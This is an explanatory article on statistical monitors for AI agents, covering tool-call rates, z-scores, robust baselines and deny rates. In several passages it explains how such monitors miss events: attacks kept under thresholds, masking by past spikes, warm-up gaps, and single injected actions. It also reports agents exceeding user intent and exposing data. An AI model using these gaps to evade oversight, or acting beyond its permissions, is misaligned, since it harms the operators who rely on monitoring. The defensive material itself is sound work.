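# Detecting unusual action rates and behavioural drift in AI agents with simple statistical monitors

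## What an agent monitor records and compares

An AI agent is a program in which a language model (an AI system that generates text) chooses and carries out a series of actions to finish a task set by a person or another program. An agent asked to settle a billing complaint might open the customer's account, read the last three invoices, compare them with the price list and draft a refund, without anyone having specified those steps in advance. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* points out that an agent may also access a system that the person who assigned the task never uses directly.

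An agent monitor is software that records what an agent does and compares the record with what the agent usually does. Companies use it to detect odd behaviour, which may come from a fault, a bad update or an attacker. The simplest monitors only track counts and shares, such as the number of actions an agent takes in a few minutes, the number of requests that other software refuses, or the share of work that goes to each tool. They raise an alert when a number moves far from its usual value. Security teams have long watched employees' logins in a similar way.

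### Tool calls and the policy layer

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format that names a program and its inputs, and the software around the model runs the program and returns the result. Each such request to use a program, file, database or service is a tool call. Reading a customer's address is one tool call, and emailing that customer is another. The stakes of a single call have risen. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that the share of tools that directly edit files, run code or execute transactions rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

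An agent's tool calls may pass through a policy layer, software that allows or denies each call before it runs. Its rules might let an agent read customer records but not change them, and block all access to the payroll system. If the policy layer denies a call, the agent receives a refusal and may try something else. The policy layer can write one line to a log for each call, whether it was allowed or denied.

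Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), a survey by a company that sells protection for agents, found that only 34% of organisations check an agent's authorisation when it attempts a specific action. Most of the others rely on periodic reviews or on permissions that they set once. Systems such as databases still reject agents that lack the right permissions, but these refusals are spread across the logs of many systems, so someone has to collect them before a monitor can count them.

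### The log record

The running example is an agent that looks up customer records for a company's support staff, with invented round numbers. During the day it averages 20 tool calls per five minutes, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far values typically lie from their average) of 5, so most daytime counts fall between about 15 and 25. At night it averages 2 calls per five minutes. If day and night last twelve hours each, the agent makes about 3,170 tool calls every 24 hours. The policy layer denies 4% of them, or about 127.

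A few lines of its log could look like this:

| Time | Agent | Version | Tool | Resource | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:02:11 | records-01 | 3.2 | read record | customer 48213 | allow |
| 10:02:14 | records-01 | 3.2 | read invoices | customer 48213 | allow |
| 10:02:31 | records-01 | 3.2 | read record | customer 51977 | allow |
| 10:02:33 | records-01 | 3.2 | export list | all customers, north region | deny |

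The time and decision columns are enough to compute how fast the agent works and how often it is refused. The tool and resource columns show what kind of work it is doing and whose data it is working on.

The agent column often causes trouble because operators let several agents share one account, or let an agent use an employee's. Their counts then merge, so a runaway agent can go unnoticed if another is idle. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends giving each agent its own identity, and the security company Darktrace noted in its account of that guidance that this lets operators monitor each agent's behaviour independently. The version column helps to explain changes. If the operator installs version 3.3 at noon and the average rises from 20 calls to 28 by one o'clock, the update is the first possible cause to check.

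The table leaves out the text of the records and the model's reasoning, which a monitor that counts actions can do without. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool invocation would be impractically expensive for, say, a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. They recommend logging only some steps and calls, and cite network security, where operators learned to sample perhaps one data packet in a thousand. Sampling seems right for reasoning text, but it would ruin the counts of tool calls. At one in a thousand, the customer-records agent would leave about three log lines a day. Logging a short line for every tool call is a better way to save money.

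More than 60% of organisations in a survey by the API security company Salt Security needed hours to days of manual work to find out what a particular agent had done the day before, according to ITmedia's *AIエージェントを「追えない、止められない」 約半数が経験する“暴走”、浮上する3つの盲点*. The survey covered professionals at more than 380 organisations.

### From log to response

To turn the log into alerts, a monitor first divides it into windows. A window is the stretch of time, or the number of events, over which the monitor computes a measure. With five-minute windows, there are 288 in a day. Shorter windows end sooner, so the monitor can raise an alert sooner, but they may contain only three or four calls, and counts that small vary a lot by chance. Longer windows give steadier measures but delay alerts.

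The monitor then computes one or more measures for each window. Suppose the customer-records agent makes 24 tool calls between 10:00 and 10:05, and the policy layer denies one of them. The velocity is 24 calls per five minutes, and the deny rate is 1 in 24, or about 4%.

The monitor compares both numbers with a baseline, the record of the agent's past behaviour, because neither means much alone. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), advises operators to collect two to four weeks of data for each agent, which is 4,032 to 8,064 five-minute windows. For the customer-records agent, the operator should keep separate baselines for day and night, because the overall average of 11 calls describes neither period. AWS also advises operators to keep updating the baseline as normal behaviour shifts, though this has drawbacks when the shift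 is slow.

The monitor then applies a rule that sets how far from the baseline is too far. In this example, it sends an alert whenever a daytime window holds more than 35 calls. The count of 24 is within the limit, but a count of 44 would trigger an alert. The alert should give the agent's name, the window, the count and the usual value, so that whoever receives it can judge it without opening the log.

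The last step is to respond to alerts. AWS recommends three routes: automated investigation for performance problems such as slow replies, human review for odd behaviour such as a changed choice of tools, and immediate escalation for anything that touches security. AWS warns that putting all alerts in a single queue leads teams to ignore real problems among the trivial ones. In a survey reported by Help Net Security, just over half of the security professionals said they typically needed at least four hours to get from detecting a behavioural anomaly of any kind to finishing the investigation and repair.

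### False alarms, missed events and detection delay

A monitor of this kind can go wrong in two ways, and even when it is right it can be late.

A false alarm is an alert raised when nothing worth acting on has happened. Suppose the company recalls a product and many customers call support. The agent looks up 41 records in five minutes, each for a customer who is on the phone. The count breaks the rule and triggers an alert, and an analyst spends twenty minutes investigating an agent that was doing its job.

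A missed event is one that warrants action but triggers no alert. For example, suppose an attacker who has stolen the agent's credentials copies ten extra records every five minutes. The daytime count rises from about 20 to about 30, which is usually still under the limit of 35. Over a twelve-hour day, the attacker copies 1,440 records.

Detection delay is the time between a real change and the first alert it causes. Suppose a fault makes the agent repeat its requests, raising its rate from 4 calls a minute to 12. If the fault starts at 10:02, the five-minute window that closes at 10:05 holds about 44 calls, and the alert goes out three minutes after the fault began. If it starts at 10:04, that window holds only about 28 calls, too few to trigger an alert, so the alert goes out when the next window closes at 10:10, six minutes after the fault began.

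In practice, detection delays are far longer than one or two windows. In March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) describes a survey by the security company Trellix in which 600 security chiefs put the usual time to detect an insider incident at about seven hours. That figure is self-reported and covers incidents of every kind, most of them caused by people. Still, it suggests that shortening a five-minute window to one minute would seldom reduce the delay by much. In the same survey, 63% of respondents lacked sufficient visibility into how employees use AI tools, and 46% named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring as a barrier to detection.

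### Alerting, blocking and reading

A rate limit also counts actions, but it blocks them when the count gets too high, while a monitor only sends an alert. A limit of 40 calls per five minutes refuses the forty-first call, whatever the reason for it. It acts with almost no delay once the count reaches the limit, and it doesn't need an analyst to respond. But a mistaken refusal stops real work. On the day of the product recall, for example, the forty-first customer has to wait. A mistaken alert only takes some of an analyst's attention, so the operator can set the monitor's threshold lower. Many operators will want both, with the alert threshold well below the rate limit. They should then log the rate limit's refusals separately from the policy layer's, or every busy spell will look like a jump in the deny rate.

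Automatic blocking of either sort is still uncommon. ITmedia reported that only 17.5% of organisations in Salt Security's survey could automatically stop an agent that began behaving unexpectedly, and that most would have to step in by hand or take the application offline.

The other distinction is between statistical monitors, which count activity, and content monitors, which read the text of requests, replies or the model's reasoning. For example, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a statistical monitor from the security company Exabeam profiles each agent by its request volumes, token usage (roughly, how much text the model processes), tool calls, web sessions and outbound activity. Content monitors look for things like prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent will read.

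Counting actions and reading their content miss different problems. If a hidden instruction makes the customer-records agent email one record to a stranger, the count for that window goes from 20 to 21. No counting rule will flag that change, but software that reads the email might. If the agent makes 300 lookups in five minutes, each may look ordinary and only the count is unusual. Counting is also much cheaper. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a finding by the AI company Anthropic that classifiers that check a model's output in real time can raise the cost of running it by over 20%.

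### Why baselines made for people fit agents badly

Much of the software for detecting unusual behaviour was developed to monitor employees, who keep office hours, use the same few applications and work at human speed. *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a TechRadar article by an Exabeam executive, describes how agents differ in each respect. They may legitimately run around the clock, and they can contact dozens of services within seconds for a single task. Their permissions also tend to grow, so an agent built to fetch information may later be able to start a business process. Exabeam sells monitoring for agents, but anyone can check these points against a log.

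A baseline built for a clerk would flag the customer-records agent every day, because the agent's ordinary daytime pace is one lookup every fifteen seconds for twelve hours without a break. The agent also averages two lookups at 3 a.m., which might justify a telephone call if they came from a clerk's account. Working hours are a poor guide to software activity in general. ClearVector (2026), another security vendor, found that most non-human activity in its sample of cloud systems fell outside business hours, though it counted every kind of software account, not only AI agents.

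Some agents do not run long enough to produce two weeks of history. Help Net Security relayed a software company security chief's account of AI activity that lasted just 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team might see the network traffic without being able to tell which agent produced it, particularly if another process had created the agent for a single job. The closest substitute for such an agent's own history is probably the record of earlier agents that ran the same code on the same kind of task, but this works only if the log records each short-lived agent's type.

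Older detection rules can misfire on agents even when they don't count actions. The security company Sophos has a rule, more than five years old, that looks for a string-formatting trick attackers use to disguise commands in PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows. The rule began to fire on AI agents because they write PowerShell with similar formatting, and Sophos has since tightened it. Human activity can also be irregular. A healthcare security leader described authorised users who log in several times in three months and then stay away for up to a year.

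### How far operators have got

The most direct evidence on whether companies have working baselines for agents comes from a survey that the security company Abnormal AI published in November 2026. It covered 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Abnormal AI sells behavioural monitoring, and six weeks earlier it had announced a product that monitors agents for unexpected behaviour (*Abnormal AI brings governance, cloud security, and threat investigation into one suite*, Help Net Security, 2026). It therefore has a commercial interest in a finding that companies cannot tell what is normal for their agents.

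Reports of the survey's headline figure differ. Abnormal AI's announcement stated that 46% of respondents called themselves "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents. Geller (2026), in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, reported this as 46% who are unable to establish safe baselines, a slightly stronger claim than the respondents' self-rating. IT Brew reported that 43.6% "had a difficult time" defining normal behaviour, a lower figure with milder wording. Both percentages describe the same 525 people, so sampling error cannot explain the difference, and IT Brew did not explain it. The 46% figure is safer to use because the publisher reported it together with the answer that respondents chose.

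The survey's other results make that figure harder to interpret. About two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at the same task, so only about one in seven chose an answer between "not at all" and "very". Opinion on a hard technical job does not usually split like that, and some of the confident answers may come from people who have not yet tested their baselines. Respondents were also confident in general. 87% said that behavioural baselining was mostly or comprehensively in operation at their organisation, and about 72% thought they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software accounts than from people. However, 76.2% kept baselines for user sign-ins, compared with roughly half for AI agents.

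In the survey, 43% of respondents said that agents would receive their largest investment in behavioural monitoring over the next two years. API integrations came second, at 14%. Respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider baselining. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that many companies lack a proper inventory of the agents they already run. She advised them to find every agent and assign each one an owner before trying to define normal behaviour.

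## Velocity anomalies and the z-score

Velocity is the number of actions an agent takes in a fixed length of time, such as the customer-records agent's tool calls per five minutes. The z-score measures how unusual that number is. It is the distance of a count from the baseline mean, in standard deviations:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Here x is the count in the current window. During the day, the customer-records agent has a mean of 20 calls per window and a standard deviation of 5, so a window with 38 calls has a z-score of (38 − 20) / 5 = 3.6. The monitor sends an alert when z passes a threshold. A threshold of 3 gives this agent a daytime limit of 35 calls, the limit in the earlier examples. The same threshold gives an agent with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20 a limit of 260, so an operator with fifty agents can set one threshold instead of fifty separate limits.

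The score can also be negative. If an agent makes only three calls in a daytime window, perhaps because it has lost its connection to the database, z is −3.4. The z-score cannot reveal a stopped agent at night, when the mean is 2 calls and the standard deviation is about 1.4. Zero calls then give a z of only −1.4, and a healthy agent with that average makes no calls in about one window in seven.

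### Computing the score

A monitor can update the mean and standard deviation without storing every past count. *Metrics & Baselines*, part of Cohorte AI's documentation for the open-source tool agent-monitor, describes one method, Welford's algorithm. The monitor stores three numbers: the number of counts so far, their mean, and the sum of their squared distances from the mean.

Suppose the first three windows hold 18, 24 and 15 calls. After the first window, the mean is 18 and the sum is 0. The count of 24 lies 6 above that mean, so the monitor raises the mean by half of 6, to 21. It then adds 6 × 3 = 18 to the sum, where 3 is the distance from 24 to the new mean. The count of 15 lies 6 below 21, so the mean falls by a third of 6, to 19, and the sum grows by 6 × 4 = 24, to 42. Dividing 42 by the number of counts, 3, gives a variance of 14. Its square root, 3.7, is the standard deviation.

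Three windows are too few for a reliable baseline, so monitors have a warm-up period in which they record activity but send no alerts. AWS advises two to four weeks. NabaOS's *Anomaly Detection*, a manual page for an open-source agent system, gives a default of 24 hours, on the grounds that most agents follow a daily pattern. The detector misses attacks during this period, as the page notes, and any such attack becomes part of the baseline.

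Cohorte AI's tool waits for 30 samples. It takes a sample each time the agent acts, by counting the actions in the last five minutes. The customer-records agent makes four calls a minute by day, so it produces 30 samples in only seven and a half minutes. The early samples are too low because the five-minute window is still filling. If calls arrive evenly, the first 20 samples run from 1 to 20, and the mean after 30 samples is about 14 instead of 20. The database monitor from pgEdge avoids this problem by requiring a minimum number of samples and a minimum time since the first one.

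The z-score also fails when every past count is the same, because the standard deviation is then zero and the monitor cannot divide by it. Cohorte AI's tool returns no score in this case, so it sends no alert. Hitachi's *3.2.5 Anomaly detection*, a manual for general system monitoring, tells operators not to use z-scores on a measure that never changes. But if an agent has made exactly one call in every window, a jump to 500 calls ought to raise an alert. A simple fix is to set a minimum for the standard deviation, for instance one call. Two calls then give z = 1, and 500 calls give z = 499.

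### The ratio rule

Some monitors use a simpler rule, which divides the current count by the average and sends an alert when the result passes a fixed multiple, often three. The two rules can disagree about the same window:

| Window | Calls | Average | z-score | Ratio | z above 3 | Ratio above 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day | 38 | 20 | 3.6 | 1.9 | alert | no alert |
| Day | 61 | 20 | 8.2 | 3.1 | alert | alert |
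| Night | 6 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | no alert | no alert |
| Night | 7 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | alert | alert |

By day, the ratio rule does not trigger until the agent makes 61 calls, more than eight standard deviations above the mean. At night the two rules have the same limit. The rules can differ because the ratio does not account for how much the count normally varies. Another agent might also average 20 calls but work in batches, with a standard deviation of 12. For that agent, 38 calls give a z-score of only 1.5, which is unremarkable, but the ratio is still 1.9.

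The ratio rule needs only an average, which stabilises sooner than a standard deviation, and anyone on the support desk can understand "three times the usual rate". It is good enough for runaway loops, which can multiply an agent's rate many times over, but it is poor at catching someone who adds a modest number of calls to a busy agent. An attacker who copies ten extra records per window, taking the agent from 20 calls to 30, raises the ratio to just 1.5. The z-score rule does little better, since the same 30 calls give z = 2.

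### Small counts and the normal curve

People often read a z-score as a probability by assuming that the counts follow a normal curve (the symmetrical bell shape). Under that assumption, a value 3 or more standard deviations above the mean occurs about 0.13% of the time, and a value 3.5 or more above occurs about 0.02% of the time. Counts of tool calls don't follow the curve exactly, because they cannot fall below zero but can rise a long way, so high values are more common than the curve implies.

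The error is largest when the average is small. If the agent's night calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, the number in a window follows a Poisson distribution. Its variance equals its mean, so a mean of 2 gives a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. Windows with 7 or more calls then occur about 0.45% of the time, roughly twenty times the share expected under a normal curve for a z-score of 3.5. The alert would go off about twice every three nights with nothing wrong.

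Many agents' counts also vary more than a Poisson model predicts, because calls tend to arrive in groups. One question from a customer may lead to lookups of the account, two invoices and a delivery record. A quick check is to divide the variance by the mean, which gives a ratio near 1 for Poisson counts and higher for grouped ones. For the customer-records agent by day, the ratio is 25 / 20 = 1.25.

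The negative binomial distribution allows for this extra variance because the operator can set its mean and variance separately. With the agent's daytime figures, it gives a 0.1% chance of 38 or more calls in a window, about six times the 0.016% that the normal curve gives.

With these distributions, an operator can set the alert limit by probability instead of by z-score. Suppose the limit should be a count that ordinary activity would reach in fewer than one window in a thousand. The negative binomial distribution gives a limit of 39 calls by day, and the Poisson distribution gives 9 at night. If the night calls come in groups and their variance is 4 instead of 2, ordinary activity would reach 9 calls in about 1% of windows, ten times the target. The night limit would then have to rise to 13.

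An easier remedy is to require a minimum count as well as a high z-score. With a minimum of 10 calls, the monitor would ignore the small increases at night, but it would also miss an attacker who made only eight or nine calls per window.

### When a count is part of its own baseline

If a monitor adds the current count to the baseline before computing the z-score, a large count raises both the mean and the standard deviation, which lowers its own score. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) cites Shiffler's proof that no z-score in a baseline of n values can then exceed (n − 1)/√n.

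The ceiling follows from the most extreme case, in which n − 1 counts are identical and the current one is higher by some amount d. Including the current count raises the mean by d/n, so the count lies d(n − 1)/n above the mean. The sample standard deviation is d/√n. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives a z-score of (n − 1)/√n, which does not depend on d, the size of the spike.

The highest possible z-score is 1.79 for five values, 2.85 for ten, 3.02 for eleven and 4.25 for twenty. With ten values or fewer, a threshold of 3 never fires, whether the agent makes 50 calls or 50,000. Some tools, including Cohorte AI's, divide by n instead of n − 1 when they compute the variance. This raises the maximum slightly, to √(n − 1), which is exactly 3 for ten values, so a rule that needs a score above 3 still cannot fire.

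Cohorte AI's *Concepts* lists the baseline update before the anomaly check, which is the risky order. The minimum of 30 samples raises the maximum possible z-score to about 5.4, so alerts are possible, but early scores are still too low. Suppose the baseline holds 29 daytime counts with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, and the next count is 38. Its z-score should be 3.6. If the monitor adds this count to the baseline before scoring it, the z-score is 2.96, and a threshold of 3 produces no alert. After a few thousand samples, the effect is negligible.

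Including the current count also distorts scores for very regular agents. After 100 windows with exactly one call each, a window with two calls would get the same z-score, 10, as a window with 500.

The remedy is to compute the score before updating the baseline. If the monitor recalculates its window at every call, the baseline should also end before the current window begins. If only the latest result is left out, the baseline still includes the result from the previous call, which covers almost the same five minutes.

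### Old spikes in the baseline

Even if the monitor excludes the current count from the baseline, earlier spikes may still be in it. They inflate the standard deviation and make later spikes look ordinary, which statisticians call masking. Iglewicz and Hoaglin illustrate this with ten numbers. Eight lie between 2.1 and 2.6, and the other two are 8.2 and 8.3. Those two are clearly outliers, but their z-scores are only 1.87 and 1.91.

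The same thing can happen to the customer-records agent. Suppose its baseline holds 30 ordinary daytime windows and two windows of 120 calls each from a faulty loop. The mean rises from 20 to 26 and the standard deviation from 5 to about 25. The limit at z = 3 rises from 35 calls to about 100, so a later burst of 90 calls raises no alert. A longer baseline reduces the effect of short spikes but doesn't protect against a long fault. If the loop ran unnoticed for four hours, its 48 windows would double the limit in a two-week daytime baseline, from 35 calls to about 70.

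Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend replacing the mean and standard deviation with two measures that a few extreme values hardly move. The median is the middle value when the counts are in order. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the middle value of the distances from the median. Their modified z-score is

M = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

The factor 0.6745 puts M on the same scale as an ordinary z-score, because in normal data the MAD is about 0.6745 standard deviations.

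Suppose an agent makes 17, 18, 19, 20, 22, 24 and 120 calls in seven windows. The median is 20. The distances from it are 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 4 and 100, and their median is 2, so the MAD is 2. The count of 120 has a modified z-score of 0.6745 × 100 / 2, or about 34, while its ordinary z-score is 2.3. In the handbook's example, the two unusual values have modified z-scores of 25.9 and 26.3.

The median and MAD can withstand bad data in nearly half the baseline. In the example with two runaway windows, the median stays near 20 and the MAD near 3.5, so the later burst of 90 calls scores about 13.

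Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest labelling a value as an outlier when its modified z-score, M, is above 3.5 or below -3.5. They chose this cutoff after a simulation with 10,000 repetitions at each of three sample sizes. The simulated data were normally distributed, so the cutoff may flag ordinary windows more often when the data are counts.

If an agent makes no calls in more than half its windows, both the median and the MAD are zero, and the score is undefined. This happens with an agent that averages 0.3 calls per window, since about 74% of its windows are empty. The operator can set a minimum value for the MAD or use longer windows.

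A boxplot rule also limits the influence of old spikes. It uses the quartiles, the two values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the counts. For the customer-records agent by day, these are roughly 17 and 23, a spread of 6. The usual rule flags any count more than 1.5 spreads above the upper quartile, or above 32 calls here. A stricter version uses 3 spreads, which gives a limit of 41. Iglewicz and Hoaglin regard the looser rule as a tool for exploration because it flags at least one value in 52% of samples of 100 normally distributed values, compared with 0.3% for the stricter rule.

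An operator who prefers to keep the mean and standard deviation can first remove outliers from the baseline. The US standards institute NIST describes a test that removes the value farthest from the mean, recalculates and repeats up to a preset number of times. The test compares the score at each step with a critical value to determine how many of the removed values count as outliers. It suits an occasional check of a fixed baseline, while the median and MAD are easier to run continually.

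### Daily cycles and changes of task

Using a z-score assumes that the counts vary around one steady mean, but the customer-records agent has one mean for day and another for night. If the operator pools day and night, the mean is 11 calls and the standard deviation almost 10, so the limit at z = 3 is about 40 calls at any hour. A daytime window with 38 calls has a z-score of 2.8 and triggers no alert. At 3 a.m. an attacker could make 20 lookups every five minutes, ten times the usual rate for that hour, and the z-score would be 0.9.

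Iglewicz and Hoaglin noted a similar problem in factories, where a sample that seems uniform may combine morning and afternoon batches. A ratio rule has the same fault when its average mixes day and night. NabaOS compares the current hour's calls with a rolling hourly average. If that average covers a whole day, it is 132 calls for the customer-records agent, and the alert threshold is three times that, or 396. An ordinary daytime hour has 240 calls, so a rise of just over 65% triggers an alert. An ordinary night hour has 24, so the count must reach more than 16.5 times its usual level.

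Separate day and night baselines are enough for this agent. Other agents may need one for each hour, or for each hour of each day of the week, but finer divisions leave less data for each baseline. Two weeks of five-minute windows give 168 counts for each hour of the day. Splitting them by day of the week leaves 24, which is below even Cohorte AI's minimum of 30.

SecureAuth's *Anomalies* documents a commercial monitoring product that combines several of these remedies. The product compares an agent's hourly tool calls with the same hour of the day over the past 60 days and computes a score using the median and MAD. An agent must score at least 5 to trigger an alert, compared with 3.5 for a person, because "agents run hotter". The hourly count must also be at least 30 and exceed the agent's own 90th percentile.

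A monitor with an hourly window will catch sustained increases but miss many short ones. For example, a five-minute burst of 38 calls adds only 18 to the usual hourly total of 240, which is about one standard deviation if successive windows vary independently.

Time of day doesn't explain every ordinary change in an agent's action rate. An agent may answer single questions for most of the day and then check a list of 200 accounts because a manager asked, and its rate will jump whenever that request arrives. In the documentation for grith, another agent security tool, *13. Behavioural anomaly* (2026) warns that the tool's filter is most likely to raise a false alarm when an agent legitimately changes task, for example from reading code to running tests. grith suggests starting a separate session for each task. If the log records the type of task, the operator can keep a baseline for each type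 instead.

Thresholds should also differ between types of agent. AWS warns that shared thresholds will produce either false alarms or missed detections. It suggests measures that fit each agent's work, such as outbound email volume for a customer-support agent and the number of commands for a coding agent.

### Published thresholds

Several organisations publish thresholds for agent monitors, but most give no evidence that the numbers work. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. For sudden floods of tool calls, it suggests a threshold of three times the baseline rate, which it describes as a reasonable starting point without reporting any tests or error rates. The guidance is also mainly about cost, so operators who want to detect attackers have even less reason to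 treat its numbers as settled.

NabaOS also uses a multiple of three by default. According to its documentation, it rates a ratio from 3 to 6 as medium severity, from 6 to 9 as high and above 9 as critical, and it halts the agent when the rating is critical. In the worked example, an agent that averages 5 calls an hour makes 18, a ratio of 3.6. The documentation gives no data to justify the multiple, but it says that false positives are inevitable in the first few days after the learning period.

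Microsoft (2026) released the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April, and its tutorial, *Agent Reliability Engineering*, includes a z-score rule for tool calls. The first example uses one-minute windows and a threshold of 2.5, and a later one uses 3.0, but the tutorial does not explain either number. It demonstrates the detector on an agent that makes 50 calls at two per second. Those calls go to a tool the agent is not allowed to use, which the detector also checks, so the example provides little evidence about whether 2.5 is a good threshold for speed alone. Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, the page for the software package that contains the detector, advertises 1,257 passing tests. Such tests can show that the code runs as intended, but they don't measure how often the alerts are right, which an operator needs to know.

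The short window is a particular problem at night, when the customer-records agent averages 0.4 calls per minute with a standard deviation of about 0.6. A plain z-score rule at 2.5 would flag any minute with two or more calls, which is about 6% of night minutes. Microsoft's detector combines the score with two other signals before it recommends isolating an agent, which should prevent some needless interruptions.

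Aegis' *Anomaly Detection*, from another open-source toolkit, shows settings that flag an action when its rate is above five times the average, or when the agent takes more than 10 actions in 60 seconds. The second limit does not depend on the agent's history. If calls arrive at random, the customer-records agent would exceed it in about 0.3% of daytime minutes, while an agent that normally makes 15 calls a minute would exceed it in nearly 90% of minutes.

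The table below applies these rules to the customer-records agent by day. For windows of other lengths, it assumes that successive counts vary independently. The SecureAuth limit also assumes that SecureAuth's score is on the same scale as a z-score. The NabaOS limit uses an average over the whole day.

| Source | Published rule | Count that triggers an alert | Usual daytime count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
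| AWS | z above 2 for a warning, above 3 for a critical alert | 31 and 36 in five minutes | 20 |
| AWS | three times the baseline rate | 60 in five minutes | 20 |
| Cohorte AI | z above 2.5 (example for cost) | 33 in five minutes | 20 |
| Microsoft | z above 2.5 (example) | 10 in one minute | 4 |
| Aegis | more than 10 actions in 60 seconds | 11 in one minute | 4 |
| grith | five times the session average within 30 seconds | 10 in 30 seconds | 2 |
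| NabaOS | more than three times the hourly average | 397 in one hour | 240 |
| SecureAuth | robust score of 5 for agents | about 330 in one hour | 240 |

The limits differ partly because the tools respond differently when an agent crosses them. NabaOS may stop the agent, but grith only adds a small amount to a risk score, not enough to block a call by itself. According to grith, detecting anomalies without confirmed examples of attacks is the kind of defence most prone to false positives. grith also applies the filter only after 200 calls, which take the customer-records agent 50 minutes by day or more than eight hours at night.

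A z-score threshold of 3 is a reasonable starting point for an agent with a steady daytime rate, if the baseline is long and excludes the current window. To get better evidence than any of these documents provides, an operator can run several thresholds over a month of the agent's own log and read the windows each one flags.

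## Deny rate as a warning signal

The deny rate is the share of an agent's attempted actions that the policy layer refuses:

deny rate = denied calls / attempted calls

The customer-records agent's deny rate is usually 4%, or about 127 denials a day. A high deny rate means that an agent keeps asking for things its permissions don't cover, whereas a high velocity may only mean that it is busy.

The count of denials grows with the workload. If the support desk is twice as busy tomorrow, the agent will get about 254 denials while its deny rate stays at 4%. The rate, however, falls when the agent makes more harmless calls. Five denials in 20 attempts give a rate of 25%, but if the agent also reads 80 ordinary records in the same window, the rate drops to 5%. Both measures are therefore worth recording.

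The error rate covers calls that the policy layer allowed but that then failed, for instance because the database timed out. When a database or an outside website rejects the agent for lack of permission, the log also shows an allowed call with an error. The deny rate misses these rejections unless the operator adds them to the count.

This log doesn't record the model's own refusals. If someone asks the agent to export the whole customer list and the model replies that it can't, there is no tool call for the policy layer to deny. An update that makes the model more cautious can therefore lower the deny rate even if people keep making the same forbidden requests.

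### Small samples and the binomial test

A deny rate from a handful of attempts means very little. Suppose the policy layer denies each call with a probability of 4%, independently of the others. In a window of 10 attempts, the chance of no denials is 0.96¹⁰, or 66.5%. The chance of exactly one is 10 × 0.04 × 0.96⁹, or 27.7%. That leaves 5.8% for two or more, so about one ordinary window in seventeen has a deny rate of at least 20%, five times the usual rate. With 100 attempts, the chance of a rate that high is about three in a billion.

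The general formula gives the probability of k or more denials in n attempts when the usual rate is p:

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n attempts are denied. The table applies the formula to the customer-records agent. The last column gives the smallest number of denials that ordinary activity would reach in fewer than one window in a thousand.

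| Attempts | Chance of a deny rate of 20% or more | Denials needed for an alert at 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.8% | 4 (40%) |
| 20 | 0.74% | 5 (25%) |
| 40 | 0.016% | 7 (17.5%) |
| 100 | about 3 in a billion | 12 (12%) |

An operator can use these numbers in two ways. The simpler is to keep a fixed limit of 20% but apply it only after the agent has made enough attempts. For this agent, keeping the chance of a false alarm below one in a thousand requires at least 31 attempts, which take about eight minutes by day and 78 minutes at night. Without this minimum, the rule would fire about ten times a night, because a single denial in a window of two calls is a deny rate of 50%.

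The other way is a binomial test, which computes P for each window and raises an alert when P is very small. The limit then adjusts to the number of attempts. The test can flag 12 denials in 100 attempts, which a fixed limit of 20% would miss, and three denials in five, without waiting for 31 attempts.

Both methods assume that denials are independent, and agents often break that assumption by retrying. If an agent requests the same forbidden export four times in a row, the log records four denials for one event. Merging repeated denials for the same tool and resource within a window before running the test removes most of this effect. The monitor should still keep the raw count, since a long run of identical retries is a sign of a fault.

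### What can raise the rate

Most causes of a higher deny rate are harmless, and the rate alone cannot separate them from the others.

| Cause | Usual pattern in the log | Further data to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed policy | A jump at one moment, often for several agents, with one rule behind most denials | Time of the last policy change |
| Missing permission | The same tool and resource fail every time, starting with a new task | The agent's permissions and what the task needs |
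| Confused agent | Repeats of one denied call, or requests for records that don't exist | Agent version and the wording of the task |
| Injected instructions | Denials that begin just after the agent reads a particular message or file | What the agent read last |
| Probing | Denials spread over many tools and resources, with few repeats | Denials of other agents on the same resources |

Missing permissions are common when a company first sets up an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks each action before it runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier will block the agent from saving code to a company's own repositories, or files to a team's cloud storage, until someone lists those places as trusted. A new user's deny rate will therefore start high and drop as the list grows.

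A policy layer that uses a classifier also blocks some legitimate actions by mistake, so the deny rate stays above zero even when the agent behaves normally. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's own test figures for auto mode: the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of legitimate actions and missed 17% of those that went beyond what the user wanted. At 0.4%, the customer-records agent would collect about 13 mistaken denials a day. The missed actions would appear in the log as allowed calls, so they would not raise the deny rate.

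Breaking the rate down by rule is often the quickest check. Suppose the customer-records agent's deny rate rises to 15% between noon and one o'clock, with 36 denials in 240 calls. Of those denials, 27 come from a rule about invoices that someone edited at 11:58. The other nine are 4.2% of the remaining 213 calls, which is normal. The edit explains the jump, and the operator only has to decide whether the agent should be reading invoices.

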